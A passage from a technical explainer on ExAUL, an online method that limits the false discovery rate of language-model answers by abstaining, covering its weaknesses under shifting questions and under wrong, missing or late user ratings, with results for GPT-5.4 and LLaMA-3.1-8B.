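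Later users can also get a long series of wrong answers. Suppose the system has given 10,000 answers with an error rate of 5% and a target of 10%. Its violation is −500, so it could give 555 wrong answers in a row and still meet the target over the whole run. A batch guarantee would not allow this if each new batch met the guarantee's assumptions, because good results in one batch can't offset errors in another.

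The simulations showed a milder version of this. In the run where TriviaQA came first and Natural Questions made up 60% of the questions, GPT-5.4 had an overall FDR of 9.3%, which met the 10% target. But across these experiments, the FDR was about 5% to 7% on TriviaQA and about 16% to 21% on Natural Questions. For users who arrived in the second part of that run, probably about one in six of the answers given was wrong.

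ExAUL is slow to correct this because it adds up losses over all questions so far and never discounts old ones. If a lenient threshold has a lower total loss than stricter ones after 15,000 easy questions, it may take about as many hard questions to erase that advantage. An operator could restart ExAUL after a known change, such as a new model version, but it would then need another learning phase.

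*Online selective conformal inference* (2025) presents a related method, OnlineSCI, that likewise limits the share of false selections along the actual sequence. It also asymptotically controls the chance that the next selection is false, given everything seen so far. Any such guarantee requires assumptions about the data, because in an arbitrary sequence the next question may always be one the model gets confidently wrong.

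### Wrong, missing and late ratings

ExAUL limits the errors that users report. If users approve a fraction q of the wrong answers, the true FDR can be as high as ε/(1 − q), where ε is the target. For example, a 10% target allows a true FDR of 20% if users miss half of the errors. Users could plausibly miss that many on factual questions, because people usually ask when they don't know the answer, and they have little reason to complain about a fluent false one.

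Lee, Jung and Park tested the effect of wrong ratings by flipping some ratings at random on Natural Questions, with a target FDR of 20%. They measured the FDR with the original ratings.

| Ratings flipped | GPT-5.4 | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 19.9% |
| 20% of wrong answers approved | 19.5% | 22.3% |
| 5% of right answers rejected | 17.7% | 19.3% |
| 10% of right answers rejected | 19.9% | 18.7% |
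| 20% of right answers rejected | 22.4% | 18.3% |

Unfair complaints raised the FDR for GPT-5.4, although they should make the system stricter and lower it, as they did for LLaMA. The tied scores probably explain the increase. Among the answers with the highest score, 14.8% are wrong, and unfair complaints about a tenth of the right ones raise the apparent error rate to 23%, above the target. ExAUL then moves towards always abstaining, so the errors from its learning phase make up a larger share of the few answers it gives.

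These random flips are easier to handle than users' real mistakes, because users are most likely to miss errors that sound plausible, and a model may well be most confident about those same errors.

The proof also assumes that every answer gets a rating, but many users never leave one. Ignoring unrated answers biases the measured error rate if annoyed users leave ratings more often than satisfied ones. Paying annotators to check a random sample would avoid this bias, but ExAUL would then learn more slowly.

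Ratings can also arrive late, such as when a user discovers a mistake the next day. ExAUL updates its probabilities before the next question and has no rule for late ratings. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (Lu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) allows for delays. Its method selects cases one at a time by p-values and adjusts its thresholds as outcomes become known.
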